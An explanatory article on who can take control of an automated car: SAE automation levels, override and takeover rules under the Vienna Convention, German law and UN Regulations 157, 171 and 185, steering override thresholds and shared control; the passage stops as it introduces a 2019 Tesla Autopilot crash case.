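# Taking control of an automated car: human override, automation that cannot be switched off, and what the car reports about its occupants

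## Who is driving when a car drives itself?

Driving automation is hardware and software that does part or all of the work of driving for a sustained period, such as steering a car along a motorway for an hour, so braking once to avoid a crash does not count. Engineers and regulators mostly use the scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards. The scale runs from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the car could drive itself on any road a person could manage. The International Organization for Standardization publishes the same scale in its own *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021).

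Arguments about who can overrule the car mostly concern Levels 2 to 4. In driver assistance (Level 2), the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road throughout. In conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives without supervision under set conditions, and a person must take over when the car signals them to. In driverless operation (Level 4), the car drives within set limits and brings itself to a safe state without anyone taking over. Equipment at Level 3 or above performs the whole driving task and is called an automated driving system.

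Automation levels apply to individual features, so one car might offer Level 2 on the motorway, Level 3 in a traffic jam and Level 4 when it parks itself. The manufacturer assigns each level based on how it designed the feature and what it expects of the user. SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. Because the level depends on the design, someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature does not make it Level 4, but is failing to carry out the duties that a Level 3 user still has.

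### One motorway trip, three times

A commuter is travelling forty kilometres home by motorway on a Friday, in dry weather and slow traffic. On the way, either a radar sensor fails or a front tyre bursts.

With driver assistance, the car keeps its lane and its distance while the driver watches the road. She has to watch because a Level 2 system recognises only some of what can happen in front of it, and a driver monitoring system, usually a camera aimed at her face, checks that she does. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE scale, says "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". If a sensor fails, the assistance fades or stops, and she immediately takes over whatever it was doing. If a tyre bursts, she feels the car pull and corrects it, as in any car. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving such systems,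 keeps responsibility with the driver even when the system began the manoeuvre. She also remains responsible when the car allows her to take her hands off the wheel.

With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver can switch the system on once traffic is slow enough and then watch a film. She becomes the fallback user, who must be ready to resume driving when the system issues a takeover request. SAE International distinguishes this readiness from watching, since a person can notice a phone ringing without having been watching it. If a sensor fails, the system issues the request and keeps driving for at least several seconds while she puts the film away. If she doesn't respond, the car may stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, though the definition of Level 3 does not guarantee even that. National rules can require more. According to Rinnovabili's *Auto a guida autonoma*, China's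 new standard requires the car to change lanes, pull over and stop by itself if the driver has not responded within ten seconds.

A burst tyre is difficult at Level 3 because the system may not be monitoring for that kind of failure, and so may not ask the driver to take over. She has to notice the car pulling to one side and act unprompted, which is hard to do while watching the film. Liability for a crash is also less settled than at Level 2. The SAE roles are technical and have no legal force. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* points out that liability may shift from drivers to the manufacturer, because drivers are allowed to look away. According to Rinnovabili, the Chinese rules place liability with the manufacturer or the system while Level 3 is running properly within its limits.

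In driverless operation she is a passenger, even in the driver's seat, and may sleep. When the sensor fails, the system moves the car out of the traffic lanes and stops. This is a minimal risk manoeuvre, the automatic manoeuvre that brings the car to a stable stop when it cannot continue and nobody takes over. The system must also deal with the tyre. If the system works only on motorways, it alerts her near her exit that she will have to drive the rest of the way. If she sleeps through the alert, the system parks the car at the roadside. She has no duty to act at any point. In a robotaxi, the company running the fleet may also serve as the responsible party towards police and emergency services. National law, not the SAE scale, determines who pays after a crash.

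### Roads, speeds and weather

All three trips depended on dry weather and an ordinary motorway. Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has an "operational design domain", the set of conditions its maker designed it for, such as types of road, places, speeds, weather, daylight and the presence of lane markings. A level means little without these operating limits. For example, the driverless shuttles that have run at airports for decades are Level 4, but they run on closed tracks where nothing crosses their path. Their task is far easier than that of a Level 3 car on an open road in the rain.

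The levels also differ in who notices when the car crosses one of the system's limits. Makers design Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor their own limits and not to run outside them. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway system that needs visible lane lines. If the lines are faded for a short stretch, the system relies on its map and the car ahead. If a longer faded stretch follows, it issues a takeover request. UNECE requires a Level 2 system only to "aim to" detect its boundaries, and lets the maker declare some that it cannot detect at all, provided the maker can satisfy the approval authority that this is safe. A Level 2 car can therefore be outside its system's limits while the supervising driver sees no warning.

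Mercedes's Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system available to American drivers, worked only on certain stretches of highway in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. Owners paid for the hardware plus $2,500 a year, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

### The cars of late 2026

Mercedes has since put Drive Pilot on hold, and BMW has dropped Level 3 from its 7 Series. FleetPoint attributes this to low demand, liability, and development costs of up to $1.5 billion, about double those of a Level 2 system. It also cites the handover, since a maker has to guarantee several seconds of safe driving in conditions its system handles poorly. In November 2026 Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* described both companies as leaving Level 3 for the time being while robotaxis advance.

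In China, by contrast, the industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models for sale in December 2025, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*. A Changan is limited to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and a BAIC Arcfox to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing. Tests have moved well beyond those speeds, with BYD permitted to test at 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026), dated 3 December. The country's first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect in July 2027; TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) covered its publication in September.

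Nearly every automated car a private buyer can get is Level 2, and Level 2 has become very capable. On 4 December 2026 Tesla announced an upgrade for China that handles city junctions, pedestrians and cyclists, and The Standard's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* gives 15 December as the date of a European Union vote on the technology. In a notice quoted in Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China*, Tesla warns that the package "does not make your vehicle autonomous". DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that Mercedes will offer hands-free motorway driving at up to 85 mph across the United States from spring 2027, also under supervision. Mercedes calls its related city system "Level 2++", but the SAE scale has no such level, and the driver supervises the system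 as in any other Level 2 car.

The public uses Level 4 cars mainly as taxis. Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla, with its new Cybercab, carry passengers in American cities, and robotaxis also operate in Chinese cities such as Wuhan.

### Four ways to intervene

"Taking control" can mean several things in these cars. SAE International strongly discourages the word "control" because lawyers, engineers and ordinary speakers use it differently. A driver who "does not have control" of the steering may still have the right to demand it back. Four acts therefore need separate names.

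An override is a human input on the steering wheel, brake or accelerator that prevails over the automation's command. UNECE defines it as temporary, and the system may stay active during it. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes an example. A large Mercedes SUV failed to detect a vehicle coming up fast in the left lane and began to move into its path. The reviewer grabbed the wheel, and the steering gave way easily. After such an override, it often took 10 to 20 seconds for hands-free driving to become available again.

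Deactivation switches the automation off until someone activates it again. A driver who has only overridden the system but believes it is off may be surprised when the car resumes steering or speeds up.

A driver answering a takeover request also puts a hand on the wheel or a foot on the brake, but the machine initiates the change, and the person may have been doing something else entirely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input. The time budget is the interval from the request until the automation stops driving or the car reaches the hazard. If the driver needs longer than the time budget, nobody is properly driving in the meantime. The alert that woke, or failed to wake, the Level 4 commuter near her exit was not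 a takeover request in this sense, because her safety did not depend on her response.

When a passenger asks an automated car to stop, the car is still driving itself. A Waymo passenger can press "Pull Over" on the screen to ask for the trip to end, but the car chooses where to stop and controls the braking and the path. The passenger needs no licence or driving skill to make this request.

The person in the driver's seat may be a driver, a fallback user and a passenger at different points in a single journey, and what that person can do changes with each role. People outside the car can also assist or drive it. A remote assistant gives a driverless car advice or permission while the automated driving system continues to drive. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object it has identified as too big to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that the object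 is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes the car directly from a distance.

Emergency responders may have the most urgent reason to move or stop a car, but the SAE categories of user don't include them. Under the SAE definitions, a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign changes the conditions the system has to sense but does not drive any car. Whether the car then follows the instruction depends on its software, or on someone at the fleet company answering the phone.

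### Two opposed dangers

A person may be unable to override the car when they understand the situation correctly, or may override it when they have misread the situation. Most rules and designs for human control reduce one of these dangers but make the other somewhat worse.

Robotaxis provide evidence for the first. In July 2026 Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles whose software failed to identify smoke, after one of them drove into an active emergency. Waymo had issued a recall a few months earlier after several of its taxis drove into flooded streets. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* covers both cases. Most adults would recognise smoke or standing water through a windscreen and want to stop.

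The case for the second danger rests more on design reasoning than on crash records. SAE International expects Level 2 and Level 3 systems to give up control as soon as the person asks. At Level 3 this is because the fallback user must be able to deal with failures the system cannot sense, such as the burst tyre. A Level 4 system may delay. Halfway round a tight bend, it may hand over gradually, as the person's steering shows that they are driving. If it is in a close convoy, it may leave before handing over, since a human may be unable to hold such small gaps safely. Its maker may also rule out human takeover to reduce the risk of a crash.

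The strength of that reasoning depends on how well the car drives. Engadget cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that Waymo's cars had roughly 65 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. On that figure, a passenger who took the wheel at a random moment would usually be replacing a better driver with a worse one. But people intervene when something looks wrong, and the average is little evidence of how often they are right. One fleet's record also doesn't carry over to another's. Tesla's robotaxis recorded more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin.

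UNECE warns that the better a system works, the more its driver is likely to trust it and the less closely the driver will supervise it. The driver of a very good Level 2 car may therefore be poorly prepared when it makes a rare mistake, but the law will still hold that driver responsible.

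## Must a human be able to take control at any time?

Whether a human must be able to take control depends on both traffic law and vehicle law. Traffic law governs how people behave on the road and who is responsible for a vehicle. Vehicle law governs what a car must be able to do before a manufacturer may sell it. Lawmakers long wrote both on the assumption that a human would be at the controls. They have dropped that assumption in stages since 2016, and the latest United Nations rules also cover cars in which nobody present can drive.

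### The Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic sets common traffic rules for most of Europe and many countries elsewhere, though neither the United States nor China is a party. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. Article 13 requires the driver to keep the vehicle under control in all circumstances.

These articles put a duty on a person but left open whether a car that steers itself stops the person from performing it. A system would plainly prevent the driver from performing the duty if it held its lane against the driver's hand, but probably not if it gave way at a touch. An amendment in force since March 2016 settled the matter by treating such a system as compliant if it meets the international technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

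The treaty requires an override or an off switch only for systems that do not meet the international regulations. For the rest, the officials and engineers who write those regulations decide, and they could in principle approve a system that the driver cannot override. From 2016, a driver's power to take over therefore depended more on vehicle law than on the treaty.

The amendment still assumed that a vehicle had a driver, but Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, does not. Under the article, a vehicle meets the requirement to have a driver while it is using an automated driving system, provided that the system complies with national technical rules and any applicable international ones, and that its use complies with national law on operating such vehicles. This applies only in the country whose national rules are met, so a driverless shuttle that is lawful in Aachen gains no right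 to cross into Belgium. The article does not require an override or an off switch, but national law may, as Germany's does.

### Germany: from driving to stopping

Since 2017, Section 1a of Germany's Road Traffic Act has permitted "highly or fully automated" driving functions, roughly Level 3, only if the driver can manually override or deactivate them at any time. The system must also detect when a human needs to drive and signal this early enough for the driver to take over.

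Section 1b lets the driver turn her attention away from the traffic, but she must stay ready to take back control without delay. She must do so when the system prompts her, or when obvious circumstances, such as the burst tyre on the commuter's motorway trip, show that the system can no longer work as intended. Whoever switches the system on and uses it counts as the driver, even while the car is driving itself, so the same person has both the power to take control and the duty to use it. She can be at fault under German law for failing to step in because the law also requires the manufacturer to make stepping in possible.

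In 2021 the legislature added rules for vehicles that drive without a driver inside approved operating areas. The Act replaces the driver with a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve manoeuvres for it. The supervisor does not have to watch each vehicle continuously. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is over a solid line, the vehicle stops, proposes a way round and sends the supervisor the data needed to decide. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out.

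A Level 3 driver who deactivates the system takes over the driving, but when the technical supervisor deactivates it, the vehicle brings itself to a stop in the safest place it can find, and nobody drives. German law thus kept a human who can intervene at any time, but reduced the intervention from driving the car to ending its journey. The 2021 rules took effect a year before Article 34 bis, while the Vienna Convention still required a driver for every moving vehicle. That probably helps to explain why the legislature wanted a named person who could deactivate the system.

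### Regulation 157: both rules at once

The clearest promise of human control is in vehicle law. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, a form of Level 3 automation, and was the first UN regulation for an automated driving system in traffic. According to its introduction, the activated system is in "primary control" of the vehicle, but the driver can override it "at any time".

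The promise covers driving only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, because the systems may not operate anywhere else. The original text limited their speed to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version raises the limit to 130 km/h. Technical thresholds set how firmly the driver has to push or turn to override the system.

The same regulation requires the system to manage all situations, including failures, without relying on her. If she does not respond to a takeover request, which normally gives her at least ten seconds, the system must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must also do so after a severe vehicle failure, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The UN rule therefore requires more of the car than the SAE definition of Level 3, under which the commuter might have had to notice the burst tyre herself.

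Regulation 157 therefore guarantees that the driver can override the automated system and that the car can stop on its own. These guarantees are easy to reconcile as long as the car has a driver's seat, working controls and a licensed person to use them.

### What the UN adopted on 24 June 2026

Many robotaxi passengers have no driving licence, and some robotaxis have no steering wheel. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes vehicle rules, voted on requirements that cover automated driving systems whether or not someone is available to take over. It voted twice, because two treaties with different members govern its work.

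UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's vehicle approvals. More than half of the agreement's 62 parties took part in the vote, which was unanimous, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has the same technical content but belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. The session report in *ADS* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues the UN's vehicle-regulation papers, lists twelve parties in favour, including the United States, China and the European Union. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

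Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Covington, describes UN Regulations as binding on the countries that apply them and Global Technical Regulations as non-binding templates. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each party to a Global Technical Regulation is expected to start incorporating all or part of the text into national law, and that a party that finds it cannot must give the World Forum its reasons in writing. China's delegate told the drafting group in January that the country's own regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

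Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will be adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties object within six months. Blocking it would take thirteen objections by the end of January 2027, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the wait as roughly one month, but the formal notice sets it at six.

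Both texts classify automated features by whether they need a person ready to take over. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, reports that the drafts call a feature "ADSF-1" if it needs a fallback user and "ADSF-2" if it does not. These categories roughly match Levels 3 and 4.

An ADSF-1 feature must check the fallback user before handing over control. The draft that American officials put out for comment required it to assess continuously whether that person is "awake" and "correctly seated", as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade association, noted in its response. If there is no fallback user, or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's new name for the safe state at the end of a minimal risk manoeuvre. An ADSF-2 feature must be able to reach that state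 without any human involvement.

The rules on manual controls differ considerably from those in Regulation 157. Inside Global Tech's overview of the draft lists disabling the controls while the system is active as an example of a safeguard against foreseeable misuse. The overview is a lawyers' paraphrase and mistakes Regulation 157 for a driver-assistance rule, so it is weak evidence for the exact wording. But the World Forum made other changes in the same direction that day, amending about 90 existing regulations so that they can apply to automated vehicles, including those without traditional driver controls. GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS task force status report to GRVA* describes earlier proposals to relax the manual-control requirements in the braking rules for certain categories of vehicle. American standards on manual controls are a separate dispute.

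Regulation 157's central guarantee is that a human can always take control, whereas Regulation 185 requires the system to reach a safe state even if no human can. A manufacturer may still fit a steering wheel and let people use it, but the safety of an ADSF-2 feature must not depend on anyone using it.

### When a user asks to drive

Many privately owned Level 4 cars will presumably keep their controls, and their owners will sometimes want to drive. The new rules are least settled on what happens when an owner asks to take over.

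In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, warned that the text could be misread as requiring the system to begin deactivating whenever a user asks. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, they proposed that an ADSF-2 feature should begin deactivating only if it can assess the user as available to drive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation understands "correctly seated" to exclude someone who is reclining or too far from the controls. On that reading, the car would not give control to a passenger who asks for it with her seat laid flat.

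The same five proposers set out how a handover should run:

- The system keeps the car under safe control until the handover is complete. It gives up steering and braking gradually as the person takes them on, and may take back full control if the car is not being driven safely.
- The person must be in a physical position to operate the controls and must have responded appropriately to the transfer. The proposal would relax the existing text in two ways: the person could look at several areas that matter for driving instead of a single one, and would no longer have to touch the steering wheel.
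- If the person is still not suitably engaged when the available time runs out, the system cancels the handover. It then brings the car to a mitigated risk condition or, if the user had started the process, may simply go on driving as before. Either way it must promptly tell the user why.

They also proposed that as soon as deactivation begins, the car must suspend films and other entertainment that it offers only during automated driving. Regulation 157 already requires this of the car's own displays when the system issues a takeover request, so they evidently thought the new text had dropped a useful protection.

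None of this is law. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group had already listed deactivation among the provisions needing amendment or improvement before the June vote. A successor group is due to first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. If it accepts the September proposals, the system will assess a user's request to drive before granting it. The 2017 German provision requires no such approval and makes no exception for a driver whom a camera system classifies as unready.

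That assessment will sometimes be wrong. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation acknowledges that driver monitoring performs unevenly in different lighting and that eyewear can interfere with it. An error can give control to someone half asleep or keep an alert person from driving, possibly just when she has seen something the car has not detected.

A companion guidance document will explain how authorities should interpret the new requirements, without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date. According to a proposed passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, when police officers or others directing traffic give instructions, an ADSF-1 car could respond appropriately by handing control to the fallback user. Even under the new rules,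 handing control to a human in the driver's seat would remain a convenient way to deal with situations that software handles badly.

### The case for each rule

The best argument for a permanent override is that it works even when the system has not detected a problem. Under a safe-state rule, the car stops only after the system detects a fault or the edge of its operating conditions. The Zoox software that failed to identify smoke therefore had no trigger for bringing the car to a mitigated risk condition.

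An override is also comparatively easy to check, because an inspector can turn the wheel and see whether the car gives up control. The June regulations depend far more on documents. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters told the World Forum that the regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its "safety case" than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

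However, an override protects people only if someone capable of driving is present and paying attention. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* calls passive supervision a task for which people are "notoriously ill-suited". ETSC was criticising Level 2, where the law requires the driver to watch the road. A Level 3 user who has been watching a film knows even less about what is happening outside. An override is no use in a robotaxi that is empty or carrying only a child or a blind passenger.

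The safe-state rule also requires manufacturers to build cars that reach a safe outcome without human intervention. If approval could rest on a human stepping in, a company could sell a car that is dangerous whenever the human does not. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party behind the regulation, makes a more commercial case for it in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). He credits the regulation with breaking a decade-long deadlock by creating the first global framework that legally enables fully autonomous vehicles. That is a reason to have common rules, but it does not show that these rules are strict enough.

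Much depends on a benchmark that requires the system to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told regulators that this comparison is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation made nearly the same complaint and quoted the American regulator's admission that the necessary data, methods and metrics "do not yet exist".

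Consumer Reports asks for independent assessment, so that safety cases do not become "unreviewed self-attestations". The industry group opposes review before deployment, partly because it believes that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess a safety case in the depth the regulation envisages. If the group is right, we must for now rely mainly on the manufacturer's account that a car will reach a safe state on its own. That is a reason to keep the override in any car that already has a driver's seat and a licensed person in it, at least until regulators can check that account.

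The safe state also has a weakness, since stopping is not always safe. A Canadian paper of September 2026 lists a parking spot, the shoulder and the car's own lane as places where the car might stop. On a fast motorway, a car stopped in its lane can cause a crash. In July, the group drafting the guidance removed a passage on how the car chooses where to stop, and left the question of stops that contribute to a collision for its next phase.

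Leaving the car where it has stopped can also cause trouble. The draft required the system to stay put after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that in much of the United States such a person will not arrive quickly. Until someone does, an occupant with a steering wheel and permission to use it could move the car off the road.

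## How does a driver's hand or foot overrule the car?

Under Regulation 157, a driver must be able to override the system "at any time". That ability depends on a sensor, a computer, a motor and a dashboard light. Manufacturers can design each part in more than one way, and their choices determine whether a driver who turns the wheel gets full, partial or no control of the car.

### From the rim to the road

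Suppose the commuter's car is driving itself at Level 3 when a lorry in the next lane drifts towards her. She grabs the wheel and steers away.

In most cars, the steering wheel turns a shaft that moves a toothed rack, which turns the front wheels. Part of the shaft is a slim steel rod that twists slightly under load, and a sensor measures this twist to determine the torque, or turning force. When the automation is steering and nobody is touching the steering wheel, an electric motor supplies the force and the rod hardly twists. When the driver pulls against the motor, the rod twists much more. Many cars also have a sensor in the wheel's rim that detects the touch of a hand, because the torque reading alone doesn't show whether the driver is using a hand or a knee.

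The steering computer now has two commands, hers and the automation's. Engineers call the decision between them arbitration. The simplest method is a switch. If her torque stays above a threshold for long enough, the software drops the automation's request, and the motor goes back to amplifying her movement, as in ordinary power steering. Software can instead add the two commands together, so that she feels the automation as resistance she can push through. It can also classify her command as dangerous and weaken it.

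Braking is simpler, because the car usually follows whichever braking request is harder. If the automation is slowing the car at 2 m/s² and the driver presses the pedal lightly enough to ask for 1 m/s², the car keeps slowing at 2 m/s². If she asks for 4 m/s², the car slows at 4 m/s².

Finally, the car confirms the change to the driver. Under the United Nations text, a steady symbol shows that the system is active. When the system switches off, the symbol goes out and a warning sounds, unless a takeover request has already sounded one. The sound helps because a driver watching a lorry could easily miss the symbol going out.

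### Steering without a shaft

Some newer cars, such as Tesla's Cybertruck, have no shaft between the steering wheel and the front wheels. In a car with a shaft, the driver's hands and the steering motor act on the same mechanical linkage. If the software keeps steering when it shouldn't, a driver who can overpower the motor can still turn the wheels, and she feels the motor's resistance.

Without a steering shaft, turning the steering wheel only sends an electronic signal. One motor moves the road wheels, and another stiffens the steering wheel to imitate the feel of the road. This can help a driver with little strength, because engineers can set the override force as low as they like. But if the software rejects the driver's command, the steering wheel may turn freely while the car goes straight.

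When power steering fails in a conventional car, the steering becomes heavy but still works. A steer-by-wire car instead needs duplicate sensors, motors and power supplies so that no single fault leaves it unsteerable. Many electronically controlled brakes keep a hydraulic path as a backup, so a hard push on the pedal still works the brakes if the electronics fail. Fully electric brakes have no such path and rely on duplicate parts, as steer-by-wire does.

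Regulation 157 counts loss of the power supply and failure of the braking system as severe vehicle failures, and lets the manufacturer use "different strategies" for override when one occurs. The manufacturer must declare these strategies to the technical service, the body that tests the car for approval, which assesses whether they return control safely. The override rule is therefore least strict when the driver of a by-wire car has the fewest backups.

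### Regulation 157, one control at a time

Turning the steering wheel overrides the automation's steering once the input exceeds a "reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override". The United Nations requires the threshold to include a force and a duration but sets no value for either. The threshold must also depend on whether the driver is attentive. She counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead, is looking at the mirrors, or is moving her head mainly to drive. The manufacturer may use other criteria that are equally safe. If she is holding the wheel when she overrides the steering, the whole system deactivates.

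Pressing the brake overrides the automation's speed control if it slows the car more than the automation already is, or holds the car at a standstill. Braking switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. If her hands are off the wheel, the automation keeps steering and immediately issues a takeover request. The designers evidently wanted to avoid a car braking hard with nobody steering it.

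The accelerator has the least power to override the system. Under the regulation, pressing it "may" override the speed control, so a manufacturer can choose not to allow this, and it must never cause the system to break the regulation's other requirements, such as those on following distance. Pressing it beyond a threshold still triggers a takeover request, as does switching on the indicator, presumably because a driver who signals probably intends to steer.

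The car also needs a dedicated off switch, which must stay visible whenever the system is active. A single tap should not be enough to turn the system off, so the regulation suggests a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. The driver must also be in control of the steering when the system switches off, which a manufacturer can arrange by putting the button on the steering wheel. Once the system is off, the car must not switch to a lesser form of continuous assistance. It may gradually withdraw some steering support to ease the driver into taking over, and emergency braking stays on. If the driver presses the switch during an emergency manoeuvre, the car may wait until the risk of collision has passed before switching the system off.

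The most important exception allows the system to reduce or suppress an input on any control if it "has detected an imminent collision risk due to this driver input". The regulation defines such a risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. Suppose the commuter steers away from the lorry while a motorcycle is alongside her on the other side. The car may resist her steering and stay in its lane, which can protect the motorcyclist if the sensors are right. But if the system has misread a shadow as a motorcycle, or has failed to detect the lorry, it overrules the driver when only she understood the situation.

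The clause permits suppression but does not require it, and the system does not have to compare the danger it has detected with the danger the driver may be avoiding. The list of required driver notifications does not include suppressed input, but the automated driving data recorder must log it. An investigator could therefore learn months later that the car had ignored the driver's steering, even if she was not notified at the time.

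### How hard should she have to pull?

For driver assistance, UNECE's Regulation 171 limits the effort needed to override the steering to 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram bag. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is a torque of 9.5 newton-metres. Regulation 79, the older UN rule on steering equipment, sets the same limit for lane-keeping assistance. It allows much more effort for steering an ordinary car in its turning test, up to 150 N with the power steering working and 300 N after a failure.

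Regulations 79 and 171 limit the force needed to override the car, so that the driver can always do so, but they set no minimum. Regulation 157 requires a minimum, so that she does not end automation by accident, but sets no maximum. Nobody can therefore tell from Regulation 157 how hard a driver will have to pull. The difference makes some sense, since a Level 2 driver is supposed to be steering or ready to steer at every moment, whereas a Level 3 user may be reaching across the wheel for something.

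The example below shows why choosing a threshold is awkward. It applies each threshold to the same four inputs, and the forces and times are illustrative.

| Input at the steering wheel | Threshold: 15 N, no minimum time | Threshold: 60 N for 0.5 s | Threshold: 30 N for 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee knocks the wheel: 40 N for 0.1 s | Overrides | No effect | No effect |
| Driver sneezes while holding it: 35 N for 0.2 s | Overrides | No effect | No effect |
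| Weak driver pulls steadily: 35 N | Overrides at once | Never overrides | Overrides after 0.3 s |
| Panicked driver jerks it: 120 N in bursts of 0.4 s | Overrides at once | Never overrides | Overrides after 0.3 s |

A sneeze is enough to end automation at the lowest threshold, perhaps while the driver's eyes are shut. At the highest, a frail driver cannot override the automation however long she pulls, and neither can a strong one who jerks the wheel back and forth. The highest threshold would exceed the 50 N limit for driver assistance, but Regulation 157 doesn't rule it out if the technical service accepts the manufacturer's reasons.

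The middle setting handles all four inputs, but the driver's steering takes effect only after 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels almost 11 metres. The setting also fails in a case not in the table. A driver asleep against the wheel might press on it with a steady 35 N, which the torque sensor cannot distinguish from the weak driver's deliberate pull. That is a good reason for Regulation 157 to make the threshold depend on attentiveness. But a driver who looks up from a film and grabs the wheel in a single movement may face the higher threshold when she is most frightened, because the camera has not yet registered that she is looking at the road.

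Drivers sometimes override automation by accident. In 2024 the American road-safety regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, after sorting 467 crashes by pattern. In 111 of them, the car left the road after the driver's inputs inadvertently switched off Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Cruise control could stay on afterwards, so the car might hold its speed with neither the driver nor the software steering. These crashes show that it can be dangerous for a car to give way too easily, but engineers can't choose a threshold from the count because it doesn't include how often drivers override by accident and notice in time.

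### Sharing the wheel

One way to avoid a sharp threshold is to let the driver and the automation steer together. The automation applies a moderate torque towards its planned path, and the driver feels the torque and either follows it or overpowers it. Researchers call this haptic shared control ("haptic" means through touch).

Mulder, Abbink and Boer tested haptic shared control in *Sharing Control With Haptics* (2012), with 42 people driving round curves in a simulator. With shared control, drivers made 16 percent fewer steering reversals than when driving unaided, and their largest deviation from the intended path fell by 11 percent. Full automation cut that deviation by 35 percent, but the driver only supervised instead of steering.

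Drivers who share the steering can still come to rely on the guidance. In *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (2015), Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter compared continuous guidance with guidance that came on only when the car strayed half a metre from the lane centre. Their 32 simulator drivers kept their lane better with continuous guidance. But when the researchers switched it off without warning, the drivers steered worse for a short time, which did not happen with the occasional guidance. The drivers' torque also varied more under continuous guidance, a sign that person and machine were sometimes pulling against each other.

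Both experiments concern keeping to a lane, where the driver and the automation mostly follow the same path. They are weaker evidence about the commuter and her lorry, where her response and the car's differ sharply and one of them is wrong. If the car resisted her input but let her push through, she would at least feel the conflict, which she would not if the car silently suppressed her input.

### Half an override on Card Sound Road

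Steering and speed have separate controls, so a driver can override one and leave the other to the automation. At Level 2 this partial override is normal and lawful. Under Regulation 171, the driver's steering overrides the steering assistance, while a firmer press on the accelerator overrides only the speed control. Speed control resumes by itself when the driver lifts her foot from the accelerator, but after braking she must take a separate action to resume it.

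Partial override can easily cause mode confusion, in which a person is mistaken about what state the automation is in. UNECE requires designers to avoid causing confusion between systems, and the car must show whether its assistance is active or on stand-by. But "active" is not a very clear indication if the system may remain active while the driver overrides half of it.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

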